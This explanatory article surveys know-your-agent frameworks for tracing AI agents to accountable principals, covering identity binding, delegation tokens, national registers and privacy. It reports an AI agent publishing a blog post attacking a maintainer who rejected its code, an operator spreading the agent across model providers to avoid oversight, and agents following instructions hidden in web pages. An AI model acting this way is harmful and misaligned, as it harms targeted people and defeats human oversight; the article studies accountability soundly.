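# Know-your-agent frameworks and the accountability of those who delegate to AI agents

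## What know-your-agent frameworks are and the argument behind them

A know-your-agent framework is a set of checks on AI agents, which are programs that can send messages, run code or pay for goods without a person approving each step. The checks establish which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission, and who can stop it or fix what goes wrong. The name comes from know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify their clients. Companies, academics and advisers to public services have proposed versions, all of which aim to make every agent traceable to a person or organisation that answers for what it does.

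In February 2026, an AI agent with no known operator offered a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is maintained by volunteers. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an agent on their own machine. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts that it submitted the change through an account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh's own *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives mundane reasons for the refusal: the project wants a human in the loop for new contributions, and he had written up this task so that a beginner could learn from it.

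At first nobody claimed the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the event to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown, and Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability". The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, which quotes an apology that began with "if".

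Most of what is known about how the agent ran comes from Shambaugh's post on the operator's statement, which the AI Incident Database reprinted under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about the work. They guided it day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have read the attack before it was published, and gave no reason for leaving the agent running for six days afterwards. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

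Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. He made these estimates as the target of the post, with no activity logs beyond the public ones on GitHub. If GitHub had required a verified owner for the account, he would at least have known whom to contact, but it is much less clear whether the requirement would have prevented the post.

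### Agents, principals and accountability

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions. Downs, in *How might AI agents make work visible?*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by whether the software can act on a user's behalf, with that user's permission, rather than only chat. For financial purposes, Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, instead defines an agent by its power to initiate or shape an economic transaction under delegated authority. This definition excludes a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations, but may include a simple script that can spend from a wallet.

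An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and to whom others attribute its actions. The provider is the company that trains or supplies the model or the agent product. The deployer puts the agent into use and sets its tools and permissions. One party can have more than one of these roles. MJ Rathbun's operator was the deployer and, as far as anyone can tell, also the principal, while the model companies and the makers of OpenClaw were providers.

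Suppose a small firm lets an agent order its office supplies. The agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, a second agent that another company runs. The sub-agent compares suppliers and returns a ranking. The firm is both principal and deployer, and the company that sold it the ordering agent is a provider. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (2026), Fisher and McCormack, who head a ledger company and the American Arbitration Association, count procurement among the things agents already do.

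Three fields use the word "agent" differently. In computing, it means a program that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. In law, it means a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, so that a contract the agent signs within their authority binds the principal. In economics, it means anyone who does a task for someone else while having interests and information of their own, and Gong builds on this tradition when he treats AI agents as a problem of delegation. It is easy to slip from one sense to another, and doing so can mislead. A human purchasing agent can be a defendant in court, owns things a court could seize, and may work harder for a bonus. The supplies agent has no legal personality and no money of its own, and it's an open question whether the prospect of a penalty matters to it. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders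 of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) uses the legal terms but warns that they neither turn software into a legal person nor settle who pays when something goes wrong.

In computer security, "principal" also means anything that a system can recognise and grant permissions to. Quadri (2026) uses this meaning in *KYA*, counting human users, AI agents and automated service accounts as principals. An agent could then be its own principal, so requiring every agent to be traceable to a principal would have no effect. The accountability argument needs the narrower meaning of a person or organisation.

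A party is accountable for an action when others can demand an account from it and can impose a consequence or obtain a remedy. Gong distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns why a model produced an output. An action can be explainable but unauthorised, or authorised but the result of manipulation. Even if the small firm could reconstruct exactly why its agent bought the wrong toner, the wholesaler would still not know who would pay for the return.

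### The model from banking

Know-your-customer rules require a bank to verify a customer's identity, find out who owns or controls a corporate customer, learn what the account is for, and watch for transactions that do not fit. The bank then has a verified name on file, so an investigator following stolen money can reach a person. The rules also make the bank a gatekeeper, since it risks penalties of its own if it skips these checks.

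SpruceID, a digital-identity company, applies the ownership rule to agents. It argues that authority traces back to a natural person or to a legal entity with identifiable owners, however many agents, models and tools stand in between, and that financial regulation already requires institutions to identify the people behind such entities.

Know-your-agent checks differ from banks' know-your-customer checks in three ways. A bank's customer is the person who would face the fine or prison sentence, but an agent acts for someone else, so a supplier could know its model, version and maker and still have no one to bill. Customers also mostly spend their own money, so a bank can usually stop at confirming that the instruction came from the account holder. The supplies agent spends someone else's money, which makes the scope of its permission the central question. Finally, the law requires banks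 to check their customers, whereas a stationery wholesaler generally has no comparable duty and will check an agent only if it benefits from doing so. Gong also rejects simply applying know-your-customer checks to agents, writing that know-your-agent "is not a slogan for software KYC". He calls it a control framework for delegated economic action and wants the checks to continue for as long as the agent runs, because an agent can change its tools or model provider after someone has approved it.

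Quadri credits the phrase "know your agent" to Tomer Jordi Chaffer, whose *Know Your Agent: Governing AI Identity on the Agentic Web* appeared on SSRN in 2025. Quadri describes that paper as an identity framework for agents alone, within Web3, the family of internet services that run on blockchains. In a short policy proposal, Chaffer names know-your-customer as the inspiration and asks for a verifiable digital identity for every agent, a record of its behaviour, and rules embedded in its code. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, he describes agents as delegates that act and transact for users. The credit is open to some doubt, because the essay *Agents Might be Helpful But How Do we Trust Them* also presents "KYA—Know Your Agent" as its author's own name for the idea. Since the banking term is so familiar, several people may well have arrived at the phrase independently.

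### The five checks

Gong divides know-your-agent into identity, capability, authority, provenance and recourse. The table pairs his questions with answers the small firm might give a wholesaler. The amounts are invented.

| Check | Question | Answer for the supplies agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | A persistent identifier for the agent and the firm's registered name |
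| Capability | What can the agent do, and with which model and tools? | Search catalogues, call the comparison agent, place orders, pay |
| Authority | What may the agent do? | Buy from approved suppliers, up to £500 an order and £2,000 a month, until the end of the year |
| Provenance | What led to this particular action? | The office manager's instruction, the comparison agent's ranking, the model version, the receipt |
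| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, withdraw its permission, dispute the action or repair the damage? | The office manager can switch it off; the terms of sale cover returns |

Other lists have monitoring or verification in place of provenance, though Gong asks for monitoring as well. Sharif, in a draft framework for agent identity on the internet, asks which agent acted, whether it was authorised, and whether outsiders can verify the evidence independently. Provenance and monitoring differ partly in timing, because provenance concerns the history of a single action while monitoring is ongoing.

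The most important distinction in this scheme is between capability and authority. An agent that holds the firm's card details can buy a van, but its mandate, meaning the actions, amounts and period that the firm has authorised, covers only £500 of supplies. A wholesaler that sees only a working card can tell that the agent is able to pay, but not whether the firm authorised the purchase. The answer in the identity row also depends on identity binding, an earlier step in which someone verifies the firm's legal identity and links it to the agent. Without that step, the firm's name is just text that any program could send. Provenance becomes harder to establish as authority passes through a longer delegation chain, here from the firm to its agent and then to the comparison agent.

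Suppose an approved wholesaler's listing is misleading, the comparison agent ranks it first, and the supplies agent spends £480 on cartridges that do not fit the firm's printer. The firm is who it claims to be. The agent was able to place the order and had permission to, since £480 is under the limit. The record shows the instruction, the ranking and the payment. Every check has a satisfactory answer, because none of the five tests whether the purchase was sensible. What happens next depends on recourse, which covers whether the wholesaler takes the cartridges back and who bears the cost if it doesn't.

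The matplotlib attack might also have passed the authority check. The operator had told MJ Rathbun to blog frequently and to answer comments as it liked. An agent can harm people without exceeding such a broad mandate. A record of the mandate would have helped Shambaugh mainly by showing how little the operator had ruled out.

### Versions of the idea

Companies that sell identity checks tend to put identity first. Vouched's *Know Your Agent* starts with which agent is acting and who authorised it, then asks what the agent may do and how to prevent misuse. Johnny Ayers, chief executive of the identity company Socure, made a similar case for the World Economic Forum. *The World Economic Forum Wants "Know Your Agent"* (astral100, 2026) lists the four capabilities he calls for: establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do and for whom, keeping accountability clear for every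 action, and monitoring behaviour continuously. Built In's *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now* focuses on marketing, which it estimates loses about one dollar in five to fraud, and asks for verifiable identities, declared constraints and accountable trails.

The claims of urgency in this material should be read with some caution. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reports that Ayers's article cites an 805% yearly rise in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites by Black Friday 2025, and more than $22 billion in online sales driven by agents. Loosemore examined a related statistic, a 4,700% yearly rise in visits to US shops from generative-AI services in July 2025. He found that most of those visits came from people using AI to research their shopping, without an agent buying anything by itself, and that the growth began from a tiny base.

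Researchers spend more of their effort on what happens after identification. Gong wants a record that ties each payment to the instruction and policy behind it. Quadri has written software that scores how trustworthy users, agents and service accounts are, and lowers an agent's score when an agent it delegated work to misbehaves. If the comparison agent began leaking the firm's data, the supplies agent would lose points. That could be a useful warning to the firm, but a person answers for the leak only if someone connects the score to the firm and acts on it. Common technical standards remain unfinished. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) was still an internet draft in October 2026, and such drafts carry a notice that readers should cite them only as work in progress.

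Loosemore writes for the organisation on the receiving end: the council that gets an appeal against a parking fine, or the benefits office that gets an application which software assembled. He wants it to have evidence on six points:

- who runs the agent;
- which particular agent is asking;
- who asked it to act;
- what that person allowed;
- whether this request stays within those limits;
- how to stop the agent, inspect what happened and put things right.

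When an agent arrives with such evidence, the service should check it and keep a record. Before any consequential action, the service should also apply its own limits, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These limits matter because many agents will carry no evidence. An agent working inside the user's own browser or phone may send the same cookies and account details as the user, so it looks like an ordinary customer to the service. This is the most cautious version of the idea, and the only one of these with detailed plans for agents that never declare themselves. Loosemore writes that early payment schemes suggest signed permissions can work, but he does not know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. Nor does it deal with the volume of requests. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax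 valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection presumably came from a real taxpayer, so identifying the people behind them would not have reduced the number to process.

Know-your-agent differs from bot detection, though vendors often sell the two together. Bot detection infers from behaviour whether a visitor is a machine, and usually treats machines as a nuisance. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes how platforms keep updating their blocklists while operators keep renaming their scrapers, and proposes cryptographic proof of identity as the way out. Loosemore insists that his scheme is "not a detector". A detector may notice that software is filling in a cancellation form, but it cannot tell whether the customer asked the software to cancel, which is what matters for know-your-agent.

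Know-your-agent verification also differs from certifying that an agent is safe. CHEQ, another vendor, concedes that identity establishes who an agent appears to be but not what it intends. A signed, registered agent with a solvent owner can still misread an instruction or follow a malicious one hidden in a web page. Quadri's software tries to catch such attacks, and in his tests it blocked or flagged 1,068 of 1,200 hostile prompts, or 89%. However, a flag only records the violation and lets the action proceed, and Quadri cites a proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever do something catastrophic. Some proposals go part of the way towards a safety check. AI Frontiers, for instance, suggests that agents might have to supply further information before opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. It also recommends that agent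 IDs generally collect little data, since they could expose what a principal has been doing, as a passport exposes travel.

### The argument in four premises

What unites these schemes is a belief about why a name helps. Shambaugh puts the background assumption well: hiring, journalism and law all rely on the possibility of tracing an action to an individual and holding that individual to account. SpruceID applies it to agents when it states that somewhere along the chain a person authorised the agent and "bears responsibility for its consequences". A good deal has to be true for the second half of that sentence to follow from the first. Spelled out, the argument runs:

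1. Others can trace an agent's actions to a person or organisation.
2. That party is the one that steers the agent.
3. It could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost.
4. Others can find it and make it pay.

Therefore, naming a principal makes someone accountable and reduces harm.

The first premise did not hold in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh could trace the post only to a GitHub account, and he could not verify the identity of the person who later made a statement as the agent's operator. The premise seems easy to satisfy for the supplies agent, at least while the firm registers the agent under its own name.

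The second premise is harder to accept. MJ Rathbun's character came from a plain text file that the agent itself could edit, with lines such as "Don't stand down". The operator could not say when that line was added. Shambaugh thought the operator had most likely planted some of the lines and the agent had added others. The model companies had also shaped how the agent would respond to any such file. The small firm sets a spending limit and a list of suppliers, but it trained no model and has never seen how the comparison agent works internally. Gong describes this kind of problem as a "control gap", where the legal person stays accountable while the chain of decisions runs through other people's models, tools and wallets.

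The facts seem to count against the operator on the third premise, because the operator could have read the agent's 1,100-word post in about five minutes before it was published. If the agent had been publishing hundreds of posts a day, though, reading them all would have defeated the purpose of having it. How much effort prevention takes depends on how an agent's action bandwidth compares with its principal's control bandwidth. Action bandwidth is the number of consequential actions the agent can take in a given time, and control bandwidth is the number of those actions the principal can examine and stop or correct in time.

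The last premise requires more than identifying the principal, because a known principal may be bankrupt or live where a court order cannot be enforced. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous and so avoided even the first stage of a claim.

The conclusion also contains two claims that need different support. The first is that somebody answers for the harm afterwards. Tracing and collecting are enough for that, provided the law assigns the loss to the principal, which it can do even if the principal could not have prevented the harm. If a firm's purchasing agent is hijacked and orders goods the firm never wanted, a rule that makes the firm pay may seem hard on the firm, but it fully compensates the wholesaler.

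The other claim is that naming the principal reduces harm. This works only if the principal knows beforehand that it may have to pay, and can steer the agent and prevent harm at a cost it will accept. If it cannot, a liability rule shifts losses from one party to another and leaves their number about the same, unless it persuades some firms not to use agents at all.

A business can also prevent losses without knowing who sent an agent. If the wholesaler refuses orders above £100 from customers it cannot verify, its exposure on any order it accepts from them stays small. This is why Loosemore pairs identity checks with limits on the action itself.

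## Tying an agent to a person or organisation

Identity binding connects an agent to a person or organisation, such as the supplies agent to the small firm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into two steps, authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions.

The link needs to identify one running copy of the agent, with its own history, memory and tools, because thousands of customers may use the same ordering product. Chan and colleagues compare binding to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. Investigators can use a plate to find and question the registered keeper, though the keeper may not have been driving. Similarly, the party bound to an agent may share responsibility with a manager who reviewed the agent's work or the company that employed its user.

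### From a verified firm to a signed order

Most schemes link an agent to a person or organisation with a pair of cryptographic keys, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The agent keeps the private key and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature.

For the supplies agent, an identity provider would look the firm up in the company register and confirm that the office manager may act for the firm. The agent's software would create a key pair. The provider would sign a credential, a short statement that this public key belongs to an agent of this firm. When the agent ordered toner, it would sign the order and attach the credential, and the wholesaler would check both signatures. If the firm retired the agent or feared that someone had stolen its private key, the provider would revoke the credential.

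| Step | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the firm | The company exists and the applicant had evidence of a right to act for it | Whether the company is a front for someone else |
| Create the key | Whoever holds the private key can sign as the agent | Which software holds the key, and whether anyone has copied it |
| Sign the link | The provider connected this key to this firm on a certain date | Whether the firm controls what the agent does |
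| Present the link | Something with access to the key sent this order | Who was using the key, and whether the firm wanted the order |
| Revoke the link | The provider withdrew its statement at a certain time | Whether sellers noticed, and whether earlier orders were genuine |

The most serious gap is that a signature does not show who was using the key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief with an agent's key can run different code and still produce signatures that pass every check. Even without a theft, a temporary worker using the office manager's unlocked laptop, or an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page, could cause a validly signed purchase that nobody in charge wanted.

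How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how often sellers check. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes options for a service to demand proof of the link once per session, at every call or on every message. If the wholesaler checks only when the agent logs in at nine, and the provider revokes the agent's credential at ten, the agent could still be ordering at eleven. Checking every call prevents this, but it also gives the wholesaler a fuller record of what the agent did.

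Binding works best where someone can refuse an unsigned request. The wholesaler can reject an order that has no credential, but a blog post reaches its readers with or without one. Chan and colleagues note that people can strip identity information from a file's metadata and sometimes remove a watermark, so a tag on MJ Rathbun's post might not have survived copying. They also think linking every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better.

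### Who gets to see the name

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents. A service may want to establish liability, offer software more efficient access, block malicious requests, or protect a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. These purposes require different information. The wholesaler needs to know only that the visitor is software to send the supplies agent a machine-readable price list. To accept an order, it needs evidence that the agent is allowed to buy, but Flanagan notes that this evidence need not name whoever gave permission. Establishing liability most clearly requires a name, and usually only after something has gone wrong.

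The simplest design shows the name of the person or organisation behind the agent to everyone the agent deals with. This suits the supplies agent, because the wholesaler needs a name for the invoice and company names are already public. He et al. report that companies selling agent-identity products generally treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, although the name may go only to the platform that operates the agent.

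In a sealed design, a trusted intermediary holds the name of the person or organisation behind an agent and releases it only under stated conditions. Chan and colleagues compare this to an internet provider that shares a customer's details with criminal investigators. Website operators would see that a verified party stood behind the agent, but would learn which party only if they had grounds to ask. Setting the conditions is most of the difficulty, and Chan and colleagues leave open who may ask and when.

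A scheme could also withhold the person's name from everybody. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so an agent could prove that a verified person stands behind it without identifying that person. This would help platforms fight fake accounts. Chan and colleagues cite an individual who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. If a scheme allowed each person only one proof, creating many fake accounts would be much harder. It would have done little for Shambaugh, though, because learning that a verified person ran MJ Rathbun would not have told him whom to contact.

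He and colleagues argue that only a link from a harmful action to a definite legal person has legal force, because a victim cannot sue an anonymous actor, however closely it was observed. This is right about lawsuits, but a victim may not need to sue. If agents had to leave a deposit before trading, a cheated seller could recover its loss from the deposit without learning who was behind the agent.

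### Split knowledge in China's national system

China's national agent-identity system is a detailed example of a sealed design. A paper by He and colleagues describes the system. They work for a company that helped develop it and for state bodies involved in running it, and the first author has a financial interest in the joint venture that operates it. The paper predates the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no figures on use, but they say the mechanisms were working in internal tests. They call the design split-knowledge binding, because two government agencies each hold half of the connection between an agent and a person.

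The State Information Center (SIC), a body under China's economic planning commission, registers the agents, while the Ministry of Public Security verifies the people. Someone who wants to bind an agent opens SIC's app, which sends them to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks their identity and face, then sends SIC a confirmation and a number called a pairwise reference. This number stays the same whenever that person deals with SIC but would be different at any other service. SIC gives the person a pseudonymous identifier without learning their name.

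The person then installs SIC's connector on a machine they control. Their agents reach the identity system through this software. Each agent has its own key pair. SIC registers the public key and issues a credential that links the key to the person's identifier. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential, and the service keeps a record of the proof.

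| Holder | What it can connect | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The pairwise reference and a person's name | Any knowledge of the agent |
| State Information Center | The pairwise reference and an agent | The person's name |
| A service that the agent calls | A particular call and an agent | The reference and the name |

Only the reference links the two agencies' records. To trace an agent, a court or law-enforcement body first orders SIC to hand over the reference, then orders the ministry to reveal whose it is. The agencies never exchange their records, so only the authority that issued both orders has the complete link. Both agencies are supposed to demand a valid legal instrument, but no technical control stops them from answering an improper request.

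For a company, the system checks the national register of organisations instead of the ministry's records. He et al. concentrate on individuals because a company's identity is largely public already. A small firm would therefore gain less from the seal than a private person.

Sub-agents inherit the link if they run through the same connector as the agent that created them. They also share its key, so a trace can show that one of the group placed an order but not which one. This rule would not cover the comparison agent, because another company runs it. That agent would need its own credential, and a trace of its ranking would lead to its own principal. An investigator looking into the bad cartridge order might therefore need two traces, one for the order and one for the ranking behind it.

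A trace can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Someone who wants to stay hidden can pay or pressure a stand-in to pass the identity check, or steal a real person's identity. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people because, they say, every real-name scheme so far has produced one. The ministry checks each person only once, so a single stand-in can bind any number of agents.

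The seal also deprives websites of an ordinary defence, because a person whose agent is banned can bind another and return unrecognised. SIC can cut off a person's agents without learning the person's name, but it may do so only when an authorised government agency formally asks. It is not yet settled which agencies qualify or whether the person can appeal.

### Binding an agent to a face

China's system checks a person's face once, and after that anyone who gets hold of the key can use it. Binding Agent ID (BAID), a research prototype that Lin and colleagues built, repeats the face check before sensitive operations. The owner's device turns a picture of their face into a list of 128 numbers and stores it in the agent's configuration. For each check, it takes a new picture, converts it in the same way and compares the two lists. If c is the new list and s is the stored one, the check passes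 when

(c · s) / (|c| |s|) ≥ τ

The left side measures how closely the lists match, with 1 as a perfect score, and τ is a threshold set in advance. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the other party that the check passed, without sending either list.

Further proofs show that the agent's configuration matches a version registered on a blockchain, that the registered program carried out each step in order, and that the data it used came from the stated servers. A wholesaler could therefore reject an order from altered software even if the software had the right key.

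The proofs establish less about the AI model, which usually runs on another company's servers. BAID can prove that a reply came from those servers, but not that the reply was sensible. A genuine web page can also contain a malicious instruction. In the face check, the formula alone does not establish that the new list came from a camera, so someone who had copied the stored list could submit it as the new one and get a perfect score, unless the hardware authenticated the picture.

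BAID is also slow. On an ordinary development computer, the prototype took 15 seconds to produce the face proof, 31 seconds for the configuration proof, and about 38 to 40 seconds for each of three turns of work. The total was roughly two minutes and forty seconds, although checking each proof took less than a tenth of a second. A buyer might accept this delay for a large purchase, but is unlikely to accept it from an agent that has to compare hundreds of listings.

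It is also unclear whose face should represent a firm. Lin and colleagues want to anchor an agent's actions to a specific natural person, but the sample agent in their paper belongs to the sales division of a laptop retailer. The small firm would presumably bind the supplies agent to its office manager, and would have to rebind it when that person left.

BAID protects privacy less well than the Chinese system in one respect. Users can prove that they have passed an identity check without putting their names on the blockchain, but the blockchain publicly connects each user's identifier to all of their agents. If one agent's activity reveals who owns it, anyone can find that person's other agents. In China's system, services do not see the identifier that a person's agents share, so normally only SIC can tell that the agents belong to the same person.

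### Public registers of agents

A credential is useful only if sellers trust whoever issued it, which is one reason for a government to keep the register. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) shows how much markets already depend on official identities. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BC partly to collect taxes, and ancient Athens required citizenship for owning land and enforcing contracts in court. Companies today must register before they can sue, but AI agents have no equivalent official identity.

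Hadfield and Koh raise the option of requiring any agent that enters a contract to have a registered person or organisation legally accountable for everything it does. They see serious legal difficulties with this, since few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid. Their support for building such registers is not independent of the proposals by Chan and colleagues, because Hadfield is a senior author of both works.

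Estonia has begun to develop a register for AI agents, which its government announced on 17 June 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The fullest description is TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, an opinion article by the managing director of e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Under the current proposal, a person would receive a registered number and could attach one or more agents to it. That person would be liable for what the agents did, and each agent could act only within its permissions. CPO Magazine likens the number to a tracking number with a log of permissions rather than a national identity number.

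The director has an interest in the programme's success. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* describes a plan for agents that act for companies as well as people, but in the TechRadar article the liable party is a natural person. The plan leaves open whether that person at the small firm would be the office manager, one of its directors or someone else, and the firm would have to know before anyone agreed to sign up.

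*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious register as part of its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The register would record each AI system as a legal object anchored to one or more identified people or organisations. Legal terms that software can evaluate would govern the object while it ran. The paper's reason is that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. It argues that any economy with both human and autonomous machine participants needs infrastructure of this kind. That is a strong claim, given that the paper still lists the architecture's registry governance, legislative basis and empirical validation as open questions.

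Estonia's is the only one of these public registers that a government is developing. Companies can already buy registry-style tools for managing agents, but Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* notes that these are private systems without government backing.

A register also covers only those who sign up, and MJ Rathbun's operator is unlikely to have done so. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would put pressure on everyone else to register. But a seller that adopted this rule before its competitors would turn away customers whose agents were not registered.

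### Privacy and exclusion

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them, and an agent may reveal more about a person than their browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose browsing might show only that they visited several airline websites, while their request to an agent might show that they wanted a flight within a certain price that would suit a medical condition and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but shared identifiers could let several companies piece it together.

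The small firm needs privacy too. If wholesalers could follow the supplies agent from site to site, they could see which rivals it was considering. If its credential also displayed the £500 limit, they would have a good idea of how much they could charge.

Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put people's safety at risk. They conclude that binding agents to people or organisations may not be appropriate for every use. An employee who uses an agent to send a journalist evidence of fraud, for example, has good reason to avoid a system that could later reveal their name.

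Other people may want a verified identity but be unable to get one. The Chinese system excludes people whose faces it fails to recognise, and He and colleagues acknowledge that face recognition makes more errors for some demographic groups. They cannot say what recourse excluded people would have, because that depends on the ministry's service. Binding is voluntary under current law, but the pressure to use it will grow as more services require it. A sole trader whom the check kept rejecting could then lose access to suppliers that accept only bound agents.

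Sealed identities resolve much of the privacy objection, though they don't help people who fail the check. A website cannot leak or sell a name it never received, and someone who broke into either SIC or the ministry would get only half of each link. But an agent's actions can still reveal its principal, as He and colleagues accept. The supplies agent has to give the wholesaler a delivery address, so sealing the firm's name would achieve very little once the agent placed an order. The seal would be more useful while the agent was only browsing or asking for quotes.

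Protection against the state depends almost entirely on trusting the two agencies and whoever can give them orders. According to He and colleagues, Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, and the architecture cannot prevent it. The Ministry of Public Security also oversees the police, so when the police request a trace, their own ministry already holds half of the link. SIC can group all of a person's agents into a single profile, and one further disclosure would reveal that person's name.

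Abuse would also be hard to detect. Each agency may keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to see complete traces, since that would give it both halves. The system does not notify the person a trace identifies. Requiring two separate orders is still better than having a single database that one official can search, because an improper trace takes more work and may leave evidence in two places.

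Cryptography could reduce the trust required. In a threshold scheme, several parties each hold part of the key needed to reveal an identity, and a minimum number of them, say three out of five, must cooperate. An official with fewer than three parts could not reveal the identity, whatever the official's legal powers. As He and colleagues concede, such a scheme would resist abuse better than their own, but they argue that it would require rebuilding the national authentication service and that the state would in practice appoint the parties anyway. Their second point weakens the case for a threshold scheme in China, but a country that gave parts to its courts, a privacy regulator and independent associations would have a stronger safeguard.

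He and colleagues consider sealed identities defensible only where judicial oversight credibly constrains the authority that can open them, and advise against using them elsewhere. They decline to judge whether China meets this condition. They also predict that countries with strong legal safeguards will have to refuse trace requests from countries without them, unless those requests go through equivalent due process. A credential may therefore be much less useful to a victim abroad.

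Victims also have to trust the authorities, because they cannot open the seal themselves. He and colleagues offer their design as a remedy for fraud, injury and breach of contract. But they also warn against tracing spreading beyond serious crime, and one of their examples is its use in civil disputes, which include many claims for breach of contract. If the authorities restrict tracing to protect privacy, many people with ordinary claims will never learn whom to pursue. Shambaugh, for example, would have had to persuade an official that a hostile blog post justified two legal orders.

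## Passing authority to an agent and recording its use

Once an identity provider has linked the supplies agent to the small firm, a wholesaler knows whose agent is placing an order, but not whether the firm allowed it. A careful seller wants evidence of both identity (who is acting and for whom) and authority (what they may do).

Governments have much better systems for verifying identity than for verifying authority. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing public infrastructure could deal with agents. She rated it strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means of confirming that a specific action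 falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". The weak rating matters to the small firm too, since a mandate is of little use if the office manager who signed it had no right to act for the company.

Eichholtzer wants every grant of authority to record who the principal is, who made the grant, who may act on it, what they may do, how long it lasts and whether they can pass it on. A service can check a grant against its own records, check with an official source, or accept a signed document that the agent carries. Finland's Suomi.fi is an official source that lets websites check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. Signed documents suit an agent that compares offers from several sellers, because the sellers can check them without sharing a database.

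### Delegated access with OAuth

The crudest way to authorise an agent is to give it a password. With the office manager's login, the supplies agent could do everything she can on the wholesaler's site, including changing the delivery address, and the wholesaler could not tell which of them was acting. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has listed oversharing credentials with agents among emerging problems.

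OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether one app may use an account on another, lets the office manager authorise the agent without sharing her password. The agent's software sends her to the wholesaler's own login page, where she logs in, sees what the agent is asking for and agrees. The wholesaler's authorisation server then gives the agent an access token, a piece of data with a scope (what the holder may do) and an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the ordering system checks it. The manager can later cancel the token without changing her password.

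Scopes are often broad. "Place orders", for example, would cover both toner and vans, although newer extensions to OAuth let a token include details such as an amount or a named supplier. Anyone who holds a basic token can also use it, unless the server ties it to a private key that a thief would need as well.

OAuth has also been vague about whether it identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that standards writers have discussed this distinction. A token that identifies only the software would not show which copy, or which sub-agent, placed an order.

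Tobin South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. It uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and specifies what the user allows the agent to do. A wholesaler could check that the visitor is an agent, which agent it is, who authorised it and within what limits. With a plain access token, the wholesaler may learn only that some approved software has permission to place orders.

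South and colleagues also propose translating ordinary-language instructions into structured permissions that people can inspect and software can enforce. This would help the office manager, who is unlikely to write access rules by hand, but the translation can go wrong. For example, "Get what we need for the new office" contains no spending limit, so the software would have to ask for one or make one up.

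### Narrowing authority at each step

Suppose the small firm is opening an office in the United States and writes a one-off mandate for the job. The mandate lets the supplies agent spend up to $5,000 in total with suppliers A, B and C until Friday. The supplies agent passes part of the work to the comparison agent, which another company runs. The comparison agent has only ranked suppliers until now, but this time it may also spend up to $500 with supplier A.

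Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out the rule that should govern such a chain: at every step, the authority that one party passes on must be no greater than the authority it holds. If A₀ is the set of actions the principal allows, A₁ the set that the first agent holds, and so on to the last agent in the chain, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ

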